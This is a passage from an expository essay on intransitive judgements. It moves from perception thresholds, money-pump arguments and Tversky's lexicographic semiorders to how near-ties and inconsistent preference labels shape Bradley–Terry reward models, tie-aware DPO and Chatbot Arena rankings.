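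Halpern then makes the sensor slightly unreliable. He assumes an error of less than 4 grains, so that a cup with n grains can give any reading from ⌊(n − 4)/10⌋ to ⌊(n + 4)/10⌋. For a cup with 8 grains, the sensor might read 0 on one occasion and 1 on another. If the robot treated every difference between readings as a difference in sweetness, it would sometimes rate two identical cups differently. It could even rank 7 grains above 9, because the sensor might read 1 for the first cup and 0 for the second.

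The robot therefore reports that two cups are equally sweet whenever their readings differ by at most one. This makes its reports intransitive. Cups with 5, 15 and 25 grains always give readings of 0, 1 and 2, since an error of less than 4 grains cannot move any of them into another group. The robot reports that the first and second cups are equally sweet, that the second and third are equally sweet, and that the third is sweeter than the first.

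"Has the same reading as" is an equivalence relation, so it is transitive and sorts individual tastings into separate groups, each with a single reading. But the same cup can fall into one group today and another tomorrow, depending on the sensor's error or on what the robot has just drunk. Halpern concludes that a judge's reports can be intransitive even if its perceptions are not.

His reporting rule has the same form as Luce's. The robot reports that one cup is sweeter only if its reading for that cup is higher by more than 1, so the reading corresponds to u and δ is 1. Halpern's model gives a reason for the threshold. A judge with unreliable perceptions avoids false reports of a difference by ignoring small gaps, but it also misses some real differences.

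The robot has no sharp threshold in grains. It always reports a tie when two cups differ by one or two grains. Halpern says that it always reports a difference of 18 grains or more, but his rule guarantees this only for differences of 28 or more. Cups with 6 and 24 grains, for example, can read 1 and 2. For differences of 3 to 27 grains, the report depends on the error and on where the two amounts fall within their groups of ten. But the robot never reports the less sweet cup as sweeter, because the error can't shift a reading enough to reverse the order.

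Halpern's model shows what is possible, but it doesn't establish that human experience comes in separate levels like the sensor's readings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Dummett argued in 1975 that vague words for observable qualities are incoherent if a nontransitive relation of indiscriminability governs their use. Halpern's distinction offers a way to avoid that conclusion, since the intransitivity can belong to what people report and not to what they perceive. Whether it does in a given case depends on the person's senses, and their reports alone may not be enough to tell.

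### What a direct comparison can miss

These replies to Quinn establish that some turn of the dial does some harm, but not that Alice would discover it by comparing two neighbouring notches. Suppose she tries notches 10 and 11 once each, and her reports are independent and follow the probabilities in the table. She will describe both notches in the same way about 70% of the time, notch 11 as worse 15.6% of the time, and notch 10 as worse 14.6% of the time. A single comparison is therefore almost as likely to give the wrong ranking as the right one. She would need about 12,000 reports at each notch before the difference between 0.18 and 0.19 reached two standard errors.

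The difference could be harder still to find. If the probability of excruciating pain rises from 0 to 1 over 1,000 notches, at least one notch must raise it by 0.001 or more, but no notch has to raise it by more than 0.001. Establishing a difference of 0.001 when the probability is near 0.5 would take about two million reports at each of the two notches. Reporting once a minute, day and night, Alice would need more than seven years. Quinn allowed his self-torturer a period of experimentation every week, but that would hardly be enough to find which notches make excruciating pain more likely.

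A longer series of neighbouring comparisons doesn't necessarily help either. *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox* (Tzouvaras, 2026) describes an observer watching an object that changes too slowly to notice, such as a man losing his hair. If the observer looks at two consecutive moments, the observer never changes his mind between them about whether the man is bald. He can change it only across a period in which he has looked away, which Tzouvaras calls a "watching gap". An observer who never looked away would keep giving the same answer indefinitely.

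The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related point by Raffman about how people use words. When people consider two neighbouring items together, they apply the same word to both. When they work through a long series, they eventually switch words, but they then also become inclined to apply the new word to the last few items they passed, so the new boundary never falls between the two items they are comparing.

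The remaining doubt about whether an unfelt difference can matter is strongest for pain, because how bad a pain is seems to depend entirely on how it feels. The doubt is much weaker for qualities such as accuracy, which don't depend on the judge's experience. If each version of an answer contains one more unsupported claim than the version before, a reader who compares only neighbouring versions might rate every pair as equal, even though the last version can be far less accurate than the first.

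## When intransitive comparisons can be exploited

A coffee drinker can end up with a bad cup through a series of unnoticed steps, without anyone intending it. In a money pump, a trader picks the steps and charges for at least one of them, so that the agent ends up with what it started with, minus a payment.

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, retells the original example, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. Mr S. can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each better title is worth a $500 pay cut to him. But he prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title. If he starts as an assistant professor, he will pay the department head $25 to become an associate professor, and another $25 to become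 a full professor. If the head then charges him $25 to become an assistant professor again, he is back where he began and $75 poorer, and the head can repeat the cycle.

This pump requires a strict cycle of preferences, each strong enough that the agent would still pay a small amount to act on it. A judge with one scale and a constant threshold has no strict cycles. If it ties A with B and B with C but prefers C to A, it has no reason to pay for a swap between A and B or between B and C. A trader can still profit from such a judge in other ways, but the usual replies to money pumps are easiest to follow in Mr S's case.

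### Agents that see the trades coming

Mr S. loses money because he considers each offer on its own. Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* why the pump fails if Mr S. knows all three offers in advance and works backwards from the last one. Once he was a full professor, he would pay to become an assistant again. Accepting the full professorship would therefore leave him an assistant with less money, and he would rather remain an associate. So he pays once, for a promotion he wanted, and stops.

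Gustafsson solves this by changing the order of the offers. Mr S. now starts as a full professor, and the head first offers to leave him alone for a small fee. If he refuses, the head will offer him the associate post, and if he refuses that too, the assistant post. Mr S. knows that he would accept the assistant post, because he prefers it to being a full professor. He would therefore accept the associate post to avoid ending up as an assistant. So if he refuses to pay the fee, he will become an associate, and he would rather be a full professor with slightly less money. His foresight protected him from the first pump, but here it leads him to pay for a job that he could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

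In an earlier pump by Wlodek Rabinowicz, the trader repeats any offer that the agent refuses. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, objects that the agent must then trust itself to choose rationally even after it has made mistakes. Gustafsson's pump needs a weaker assumption, because the agent accepts the first offer and has no further choices.

Dougherty's own pump doesn't depend on predictions. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. A trader offers her three swaps, each at a small price. She can trade her vanilla for strawberry, her strawberry for chocolate, and her chocolate for vanilla. Each swap gives her a flavour she prefers, whether or not she accepts the other offers. She accepts all three and ends up with a pint of each flavour, as before, but less money. The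 argument assumes that her preference between two flavours doesn't depend on what else she has, and that accepting one offer doesn't influence her decisions about the others.

### Free swaps between options that tie

A trader can start exploiting a threshold judge by offering free swaps. Take the earlier values of 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.2 for C, with a threshold of 1. Suppose an agent starts with C. It accepts any free swap unless the new option is detectably worse, but pays for a swap only if the new option is detectably better even after subtracting the price.

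1. The trader offers B for C. The loss is 0.6, which the agent doesn't detect, so it accepts.
2. The trader offers A for B. The loss is again 0.6, and the agent accepts.
3. The trader offers C for A at a price p, measured on the same scale. The agent accepts if 1.2 − p > 1, so it will pay any price below 0.2.

The agent has C again but has lost almost 0.2. After seven rounds, it would have lost more than the difference between A and C.

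A longer chain of free swaps makes the pump more profitable. If each swap lowers the value by δ, the largest loss the agent can't detect, then k swaps lower it by kδ, and the agent will pay almost (k − 1)δ to return to the original option. Luce's coffee drinker, with a threshold of half a cube, could go from one cube to five in eight free swaps. He would then pay up to about seven eighths of the value he has lost to get his first cup back.

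One defence is to refuse swaps between tied options. Gustafsson calls a pump "non-forcing" if the agent could rationally refuse it at some step. He considers such pumps implausible as exploitation schemes because the agent may accept one swap and refuse the next, in which case the trader has only exchanged one option for another. But if the ties hide real differences, the agent can lose from a single swap. A trader who can see that C is better than B has already gained 0.6 after the first swap, whether or not the agent ever pays to get C back. Gustafsson also points out that losing to someone who knows more need not be irrational. On that view, the agent in this example loses value because it lacks information.

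Now suppose that the agent trades only for gains it can detect, so the new option, minus any price, must be better than what it has by more than δ. Every trade then raises the value of its holdings by more than δ, so no series of trades can leave it with the option it started with and less money.

This rule makes the agent miss some improvements. If it has B and the trader offers C for free, it refuses, because the gain of 0.6 is too small to detect. But however many offers there are, it can't end up with an option more than δ worse than the best one offered. If it refused the best option, what it had at the time was at most δ worse, and later trades could only have raised the value. Small improvements can also add up, provided the agent compares each offer with what it has rather than with the previous offer. Starting from A, it refuses B but accepts C.

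The order of the offers still affects which option the agent ends up with. Suppose another option, D, is worth 2. Starting from A, the agent will take D if it sees D first, but if it sees C first, it will take C and then refuse D because D is only 0.8 better.

The guarantee also depends on a sharp threshold. A judge with fluctuating impressions, as in Thurstone's model, sometimes reports a gain where there is a loss. With the threshold of 1 and the fluctuations used earlier, it prefers A to B in 13% of comparisons. A trader who kept offering A for B would therefore need about eight attempts on average before the agent accepted, and by the agent's own estimates each decision would follow the rule.

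An agent can also accept free swaps but keep track of what it has given up. In an essay about whether advanced AI agents will maximise expected utility, EJT describes a policy of never choosing an option if the agent strictly prefers one it has already turned down. The policy is meant for agents with incomplete preferences, which sometimes neither prefer one of two options nor regard them as equally good, but it also works for the threshold judge. The agent swaps C for B, then refuses A because it can tell that A is worse than C. If it always follows this policy, it can never fall more than δ below the best option it has turned down. This requires it to remember all those options and compare each new offer with them.

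Gustafsson doubts that rationality could require such a policy. Once C is no longer available, the agent can choose only between B and A, which it regards as equally good, so he sees nothing irrational in taking A. EJT replies that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences. An advanced AI agent could therefore follow it without losing anything, and would have a good reason to, whether or not rationality requires it.

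### When a second quality breaks the ties

Refusing to trade on ties doesn't help if something else breaks them. Voorhoeve and Binmore adapt an example in which three job applicants have scores for intelligence and experience:

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

An employer treats two scores as similar if they differ by 1 or less. If one applicant scores higher on both qualities, the employer chooses that applicant. Otherwise, if the applicants are similar on only one quality, the employer ignores that quality and chooses the one who scores higher on the other. If neither rule applies, the employer chooses the more intelligent applicant.

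No applicant in the table is better than another in both intelligence and experience. Applicants x and y are similar in intelligence, so the employer chooses x, who has more experience. For the same reason, the employer chooses y over z. But x and z differ by 2 in intelligence and by 4 in experience. Neither difference is small enough to ignore, so the employer chooses z, who is more intelligent. The employer's choices therefore form a strict cycle, with x over y, y over z and z over x.

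On intelligence alone, the verdicts would form a semiorder: x ties with y, y ties with z, and z is better than x. Experience breaks both ties in favour of the less intelligent applicant, much as the weekly payments broke the self-torturer's ties in favour of more pain. Mr S. follows a similar rule, since he ignores a difference of $500 but not one of $1,000. A trader can pump such an agent without any free swaps, because the agent wants every trade. Swapping only for detectable gains doesn't protect the agent, because the differences in experience are detectable.

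Voorhoeve and Binmore took the numbers from Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, who used them to illustrate a lexicographic semiorder. Tversky also gave a general account of when comparing options quality by quality leads to cycles. Suppose that a judge notes the difference d between x and y on each quality, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage with a function φ, and adds up the results:

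x ≻ y exactly when φ₁(d₁) + φ₂(d₂) + … + φₙ(dₙ) > 0

Tversky proved that with three or more qualities, preferences are always transitive only if every φ is linear, so that a difference twice as large counts twice as much. With two qualities, both φ functions must be the same apart from a change of units. With one quality, there is no restriction. The theorem assumes that each φ rises continuously, and a threshold is an extreme case in which small differences count for nothing. A judge who gives each option a total score and compares the totals will always have transitive preferences.

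Sellers can profit from this way of choosing without completing a cycle. Tversky describes a man who means to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, then a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64. Each added cost seems negligible. After more such additions, the man ends up with a $2,593 car, although he would rather have the basic one than pay $504 for all the extras.

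### Whether people's preferences really cycle

In his first experiment, Tversky offered people choices between five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prizes as numbers but the chances of winning only as black sectors on a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the gamble with the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the one with the better chance of winning when comparing a and e. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who tended to do this. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder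 to remember.

For six of the eight participants, the majority choices formed cycles. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Tversky found statistically significant violations of transitivity in five participants. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the predicted pattern with these gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the gaps between the probabilities.

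A second experiment used college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students, estimated how large a difference in ability each of them ignored, and wrote profiles to match. The students' choices formed a cycle in 30.7% of the sets of three applicants they compared. Tversky calculated that the rate would be 19.9% if the students had transitive preferences but chose inconsistently, and 30.2% if they followed lexicographic semiorders. None of the students realised that their choices were intransitive, and a few demanded to see the record.

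Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute the evidence from the first experiment. They point out that Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky's test used the wrong reference distribution. With the correct distribution, only one participant's violation of transitivity was significant.

They also argue that one person's majority choices can cycle even when that person never has a cyclic preference, just as the pooled votes of consistent annotators can. In their example, an academic teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at whichever of three places is nearest. Her ranking of the places is consistent on any given day but changes from day to day, and her choices over many weeks form a majority cycle.

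If a person switches between consistent rankings in this way, the choice probabilities for any three options must satisfy:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

Tversky's first participant chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time, so he should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time, but he did so only 15% of the time. With only 20 choices per pair, however, some shortfall is likely by chance, and a test of all his choices together gave a p-value of 0.34. Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation in only one of Tversky's eight participants, although Tversky had selected them for apparent intransitivity.

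They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, again with 20 choices per pair. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices violated the condition significantly, both from the same student. In simulations, their test detected 76.6% of violations on average, so it should have found cycles if they were common and reasonably strong.

Regenwetter and colleagues' results don't rule out cyclic preferences, and they concede that some mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same choices. Both experiments also forced participants to choose, so neither could record ties, and random picks between tied gambles can easily produce majority cycles. A Bayesian comparison from 2005 supported Tversky's conclusions, but it didn't include the possibility that people switch between consistent rankings.

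Later work is also divided. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices between gambles fitted any lexicographic semiorder. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's gambling task. They use a simplified version of his additive model that can produce either transitive or intransitive preferences. So it is uncertain how often people's preferences really cycle, but anyone who follows the employer's rule will have cyclic preferences among applicants like x, y and z.

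Tversky doubted that following such a rule was irrational. Comparing options one quality at a time takes less effort than combining each option's qualities into a total, and usually leads to a good choice. He added that people who use such shortcuts implicitly assume that "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods." Voorhoeve and Binmore agree that the rule is reasonable in most situations, but consider following it a mistake when someone has arranged the options to exploit it.

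They suggest comparing every option with a single distant baseline. The self-torturer could ask how much money she would need at setting 0 to be as well off as at setting 11, and then ask the same about setting 749. If the answers were $60,000 and minus $50,000, setting 11 would be better. No small difference is ignored as long as the settings are far from the baseline, and the amounts of money put all the settings on one scale. The method doesn't work for settings close to 0, which she would have to compare with a more distant baseline. She can also repeat the comparisons with setting 1,000 as the baseline to see whether the ranking changes.

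### Turning ties into a cycle with gambles

Gustafsson wants to show that intransitive indifference is irrational even when there is only one quality and no strict cycle. His first method uses small premiums. Suppose a person is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but prefers C to A. If the price of C rises slightly, she should still prefer C to A, but she should now prefer B to C. Charging a little more for B as well then makes her prefer A to B. At the new prices, she prefers C to A, A to B and B to C, which is a strict cycle.

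Gustafsson recognises that this assumes part of what he wants to prove. A person might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the trip to Boston cost a dollar. He replies that ties which survive small premiums are open to a different pump, in which the agent pays a small fee to avoid later choices that might leave it worse off. EJT's policy of never choosing anything worse than a rejected option is meant to block such pumps. For the threshold judge, the premium argument fails because a small premium doesn't break the tie between B and C. C is worth 1.2 and B is worth 0.6, so C would have to lose more than 1.6 before the judge preferred B.

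His second method uses gambles and avoids this difficulty. Exactly one of three events will happen, and each gamble gives a different prize in each event:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | C |
| G2 | B | C | A |
| G3 | C | A | B |

Gustafsson assumes a dominance principle: if one gamble is at least as good as another in every event, and better in some event that might happen, a rational agent prefers it. G1 and G2 give equally good prizes in event 1 (A and B) and event 2 (B and C). In event 3, G1 gives C and G2 gives A, and C is better. The agent therefore prefers G1 to G2. By the same reasoning, it prefers G2 to G3 and G3 to G1.

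This is a strict cycle, so the pump in which Mr S. pays to keep his job works here too. The agent starts with G1. The trader first offers to leave the agent alone for a fee, then offers G2, then G3. With the earlier values, the agent will pay any fee below 0.2, because G1 minus the fee is still detectably better than G2 in event 3 and not detectably worse in the other two events.

But if the events are equally likely, the three gambles are equally good, because each gives a one-in-three chance of each of A, B and C, with an average value of 0.6. The agent prefers G1 to G2 because it notices the gain of 1.2 in event 3 but not the losses of 0.6 in events 1 and 2. The events correspond to the qualities in Tversky's model, where a judge who ignores small differences can prefer an option with one large advantage to an option with several small ones. An agent that compares gambles event by event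 can therefore be pumped even if it swaps only for detectable gains.

The dominance principle requires G1 to be at least as good as G2 in every event, but the threshold judge knows only that it can't detect a difference in events 1 and 2. If it compared the gambles by their average values, it would find a three-way tie and refuse to pay. It could also rank B above A by comparing each with C, and Gustafsson accepts that people can tell two cups of coffee apart this way. Once the judge ranks all three options, G1 no longer dominates G2. The pump still works on someone who treats options he can't tell apart as equally good, such as a coffee drinker who cares only about what he can taste in a direct comparison.

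Only an unusual trader would set all this up. Gustafsson accepts this because he thinks that whether preferences are rational shouldn't depend on whom the agent happens to meet. He isn't trying to show that intransitive preferences are likely to cost anyone money.

### Plans and preferences about the past

Mr S. could also protect himself with a plan, much as Quinn thought the self-torturer should. If he decides at the start to refuse every offer and sticks to it, he remains a full professor and pays nothing.

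Gustafsson replies that when the assistant post comes up, Mr S. will still prefer it to the job he has, so refusing it means acting against his own preference. If making the plan changes what he prefers, he has escaped the pump by giving up the cyclic preferences, which is what he should do according to the argument. If the plan makes it impossible for him to accept, he had an extra option, binding himself, that the original example didn't include. Gustafsson is answering people who defend cyclic preferences as rational. His replies don't show that planning fails in practice, and an agent that can easily bind itself is at little risk of being exploited by the department head.

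Another objection is that Mr S. may care how he reached his final position as well as what it is. Someone who likes to live in three cities in turn, and pays to move each year, is back in the first city after three years with less money, but nobody has cheated her. Similarly, Mr S. might object to paying for a job he could have kept for nothing, and so refuse the fee. His preferences would then be about whole histories, and "full professor" and "full professor who paid needlessly" would be different outcomes.

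Some distinctions of this kind are clearly reasonable. Levy recounts an example from the philosopher John Broome in which Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. He would feel like a coward if he stayed at home instead of mountaineering, but not if he stayed at home instead of going to Rome. Staying at home is therefore two different outcomes for him, so his preferences don't form a cycle. Levy argues that, for the same reason, preferences between pairs of options don't determine what a person would want if all three were available, and Maurice could happily choose Rome.

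But as Gustafsson and Levy both point out, if agents could always redescribe their options in this way, no series of choices would count as intransitive. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. He thinks it is irrational to care about having been pumped for its own sake, because by the time Mr S. considers the fee, he knows that he would trade the job away if he refused to pay, so he has already lost the chance to keep it for nothing.

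The agent swapped C for B and then B for A because it detected no loss in either swap, and it then paid to get C back. We therefore can't justify its trades by saying that it valued the trading itself.

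## What a score learns from near-ties and inconsistent labels

The agents in money-pump arguments act directly on their own comparisons, but a policy trained with a reward model responds only to the fitted scores. The harm a judge's ties can do therefore depends on how they affect those scores.

### Fitting a score to a judge who guesses

Suppose the judge with a threshold of 1 compares options A, B and C, worth 0, 0.6 and 1.2. The labelling form has no "equal" button, so the judge flips a coin whenever a difference is too small to detect. Over many labels, B beats A half the time, C beats B half the time, and C beats A every time.

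The Bradley–Terry model can't match all three rates. The two coin flips call for equal scores, but C's perfect record against A calls for an infinite gap. If developers collect equally many labels for each pair, the most likely scores put B halfway between A and C, and the gap g between neighbours solves

σ(g) + σ(2g) = 1.5

where σ is the logistic function. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for C in one comparison with B and one with A, and the right side is the number C actually averages. The solution is g ≈ 0.76.

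| Comparison | Judge | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| B beats A | 50% | 68% |
| C beats B | 50% | 68% |
| C beats A | 100% | 82% |

The fit recovers the order of the three options, including two rankings that the judge could not make directly. But it mispredicts the judge's behaviour, giving a moderate preference where the judge was guessing and an uncertain choice where the judge was certain. The distances between the scores are also unreliable, because B could be worth anything from 0.2 to 1.0 without changing any verdict, and the fit would still put it in the middle.

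The gaps also depend on how many comparisons of each pair the developers collect. If comparisons of C with A are a tenth as common as those of each of the other two pairs, the gap between neighbours shrinks to 0.17, and the model gives C only a 58% chance against A. If they are ten times as common, the gap grows to 1.67. Without any comparisons of C with A, all three scores are equal. If the developers discard the ties, no data about B remain, and the gap between A and C grows until a penalty on large scores or the end of training stops it.

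### What third options reveal

As with the self-torturer's settings, a third option can reveal which of two tied options is better: A loses to C and B does not, so B ranks above A. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021), in *Unit representation of semiorders*, define this ranking for semiorders in general and call it the trace. An option x ranks at least as high as y in the trace if two conditions hold for every option z:

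- if y beats z, then x beats z;
- if z beats x, then z beats y.

The trace of a semiorder is transitive and ranks every pair of options. It could fail to rank x and y only if x did better against one option and y did better against another, which the semiorder axioms rule out.

If developers compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores rank options in the same order as the trace. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) explain in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard fit with a penalty on large scores ranks options by average win rate. An option higher in the trace does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one, so its average is higher.

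When some pairs are missing from the dataset, the scores can contradict the trace even though the judge is consistent. Suppose we add two options, D worth −1.1 and E worth −0.3, and the dataset contains only four pairs in equal numbers: A with D, D with E, E with B, and B with A. The judge picks A over D and flips a coin on the other three. The best fit then ranks A first, followed by B, E and D, and predicts that A beats B 64% of the time, although B is better by 0.6. A direct comparison of B with D would have helped, because the judge would have picked B every time. Typical reward-modelling datasets contain very few of the possible pairs, so ranking near-ties correctly depends heavily on what the network has learned from other text.

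A threshold also gives some information about the distances between options. Gilboa and Lapson (1995), in *Aggregation of Semiorders*, point out that the utility function behind a semiorder is almost unique, whereas any increasing transformation of an ordinary ranking's utility function represents the ranking equally well. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* explains why. When the options vary continuously, we can stretch or squeeze the utility scale within an interval as long as the threshold δ, but we have to preserve the number of δ-sized steps between distant options. If x is more than four steps above y and y is at most two steps above z, then the difference between x and y is larger than the difference between y and z.

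Gilboa and Lapson apply this to options with several components, such as a gamble with a prize for each event. In an expected-utility theory like Leonard Savage's, a person weights each prize by a subjective probability. They find that such a theory needs much weaker axioms for semiorders than for preferences with transitive indifference.

A similar result covers groups of people. Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, base comparisons between people on their thresholds. In the working paper, they assume a condition called Consistency: if a choice affects only one person, society prefers one option to the other exactly when that person does. For allocations that differ by whole numbers of thresholds for each person, society's utility must then be

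u₀ = c + u₁/δ₁ + u₂/δ₂ + … + uₙ/δₙ

so a person with half the threshold gets twice the weight. Pooled preference labels lean the same way. If one annotator always picks X over Y, and another slightly favours Y but can't detect the difference and guesses, X wins 75% of the labels. But Bradley–Terry fitting doesn't apply the 1/δ weights, and it isn't obvious that sharper annotators should count for more when the disagreement is about values.

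*Two impossibility results for social choice under individual indifference intransitivity* derives a contradiction from Consistency and another plausible condition, that if society is indifferent to each of two people's changes separately, it should be indifferent to both combined. The conflict arises because, as in the sum above, two changes worth 0.6 of a threshold each are too small for society to notice separately, but together they are worth 1.2 thresholds.

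### Models with room for a tie

If annotators may report ties, developers can use a model that predicts them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, compare two such extensions of Bradley–Terry. Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, adds a threshold α. With d = r(x) − r(y):

P(x beats y) = σ(d − α)
P(y beats x) = σ(−d − α)
P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α)

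This describes a judge whose impressions fluctuate and who reports a tie whenever the difference between them is smaller than α. Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a different requirement, that the ratio of x's wins to y's wins should stay what it is under Bradley–Terry, e^d. Davidson also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2νe^(−d/2))
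P(tie) = 2νe^(−d/2) × P(x beats y)

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues choose both parameters so that equally good options tie half the time, which makes α = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ν = 1. The chances of a win, a tie and a loss for x are then:

| Gap d | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 0.6 | 38%, 47%, 15% | 33%, 49%, 18% |
| 1.2 | 53%, 38%, 9% | 42%, 46%, 13% |
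| 3 | 87%, 11%, 2% | 67%, 30%, 3% |

Either model can match, as closely as one likes, a judge who ties A with B and B with C but prefers C to A. In the Rao–Kupper model, this can be done by setting α between the two smaller score gaps and the larger one, then multiplying the scores and α by a large number. All three predictions approach certainty as the multiplier grows. Because a larger multiplier always improves the fit, the scores and α grow without limit unless the developers penalise large values.

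### Training on tied and graded labels

Chen and colleagues tested the two models in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reward is the policy's log-probability for a response minus the original policy's, multiplied by a scaling factor. In one experiment, the researchers had a language model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair.

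Ordinary DPO requires a winner in every pair, so in each tied pair the translation with the slightly higher score became the winner. Adding these pairs lowered translation quality. The tie-aware versions could include the same pairs, labelled as ties, without that loss. With both methods, the tied pairs kept the trained policy closer to the original one. Chen and colleagues explain that if a pair is truly 50–50, the ideal policy should keep the original ratio between the probabilities of the two responses.

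Christiano and colleagues used a simpler approach that keeps Bradley–Terry and counts a tie as half a win for each response. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove that the expected training loss depends only on the average label. For the judge who flips coins, half-wins and forced choices therefore lead to the same scores in the long run. Half-wins are less noisy, though, which lowers a standard bound on overfitting.

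This assumes that allowing ties doesn't change the average label. It does change slightly for the judge with fluctuating impressions described earlier. B's average against A falls from 66% with forced choices to 63% when ties are allowed.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a strong reward model generated all the labels, so the assumption held by construction. A small Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, rose from 76.7% with two-way labels to 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. The benefit of including more ties was less clear. With dataset size fixed, making half the pairs ties raised a Gemma model's accuracy on held-out data from 93.6% to 95.3%, but its RewardBench accuracy stayed about the same, at 82.8% compared with 83.2%. Both models failed when trained only on ties, since giving every response the same score fits such data perfectly.

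Liu and colleagues regard the Rao–Kupper threshold as an unnecessary complication, because a reward model has to guide a policy and doesn't need to predict ties. They add that a five-level version would need several thresholds, which would be hard to tune. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoid this tuning in *Beyond Binary Preferences* by learning the thresholds along with the scores. Each label, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", corresponds to an interval of score gaps, with ties in the middle. They prove that if every training example falls in the right interval, scaling up all the scores and thresholds together always lowers the loss, so they penalise large thresholds.

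Trained on the HelpSteer2 dataset, their model made 282 errors on RewardBench, against 433 for ordinary Bradley–Terry. The average gap in the wrong direction fell from 3.8 to 0.5, though part of that drop may only reflect smaller scores overall, because the penalty on thresholds also holds down the scores. On 448 held-out examples, the model predicted the annotators' exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Adding thresholds to an already trained reward model got within one level at most 48.7% of the time. This suggests that the graded labels improve the scores themselves as well as their interpretation.

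### How fitting removes loops

So far the judge has had a single scale. Without one, the win rates may not fit any set of scores. Under Bradley–Terry, if x beats y with probability p, the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) equal r(x) − r(y). These differences sum to zero around any loop of comparisons, so the log-odds must too. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the converse for comparisons that connect all the options: if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, some set of scores matches the win rates exactly.

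When they don't, a method called Hodge decomposition, which Jiang and colleagues introduced to ranking, divides the log-odds into a part made up of score differences and a part that circulates around loops. Suppose the judge flips coins as before but picks C over A only 75% of the time. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the division is:

| Comparison | Observed log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
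|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| C over B | 0 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| C over A | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The cyclic part favours C over A, A over B and B over C, but nobody in the example holds those preferences. The judge's only verdicts are ties and a win for the better option. A threshold can produce a cyclic part in the log-odds, so finding one does not prove that the preferences are cyclic.

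Xing shows that when win rates are close to 50%, Bradley–Terry fitting keeps roughly the score part and discards the rest. In this example the exact fit has gaps of 0.34 instead of 0.37. The loss in predictive accuracy is about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part.

If a judge's preferences form a loop, the options in the loop can all get the same score. Suppose a judge ranks five options from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and picks the higher-ranked option in each pair 90% of the time, except that option 2 beats option 4 at the same rate. Options 2, 3 and 4 now form a loop. Each usually beats option 1, loses to option 5, and wins one comparison and loses one inside the loop. All three have the same average win rate, so the fit gives them the same score, 1.93 above option 1 and 1.93 below option 5. Similarly, a small neural network trained on a ranked list with a loop places the looped items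 close together but still recovers the overall order reasonably well.

A loop in one part of the ranking therefore doesn't necessarily distort the rest. But someone who looks only at the scores can't tell whether options 2, 3 and 4 are equally good, too similar for the judge to distinguish, or different in ways that the judge weighs inconsistently.

Xing also measured the cyclic part in human votes from Chatbot Arena. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 language models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds, compared with about 2.5% expected from noise alone (p < 0.01). Counting ties as half-wins weakened the result (p = 0.06). The votes mix many prompts and people, so they don't show that any individual voter has cyclic preferences. A single score per model still describes these votes very well on average, since the best set of scores lost only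 0.0034 bits per comparison.

### Differences that are hard to see

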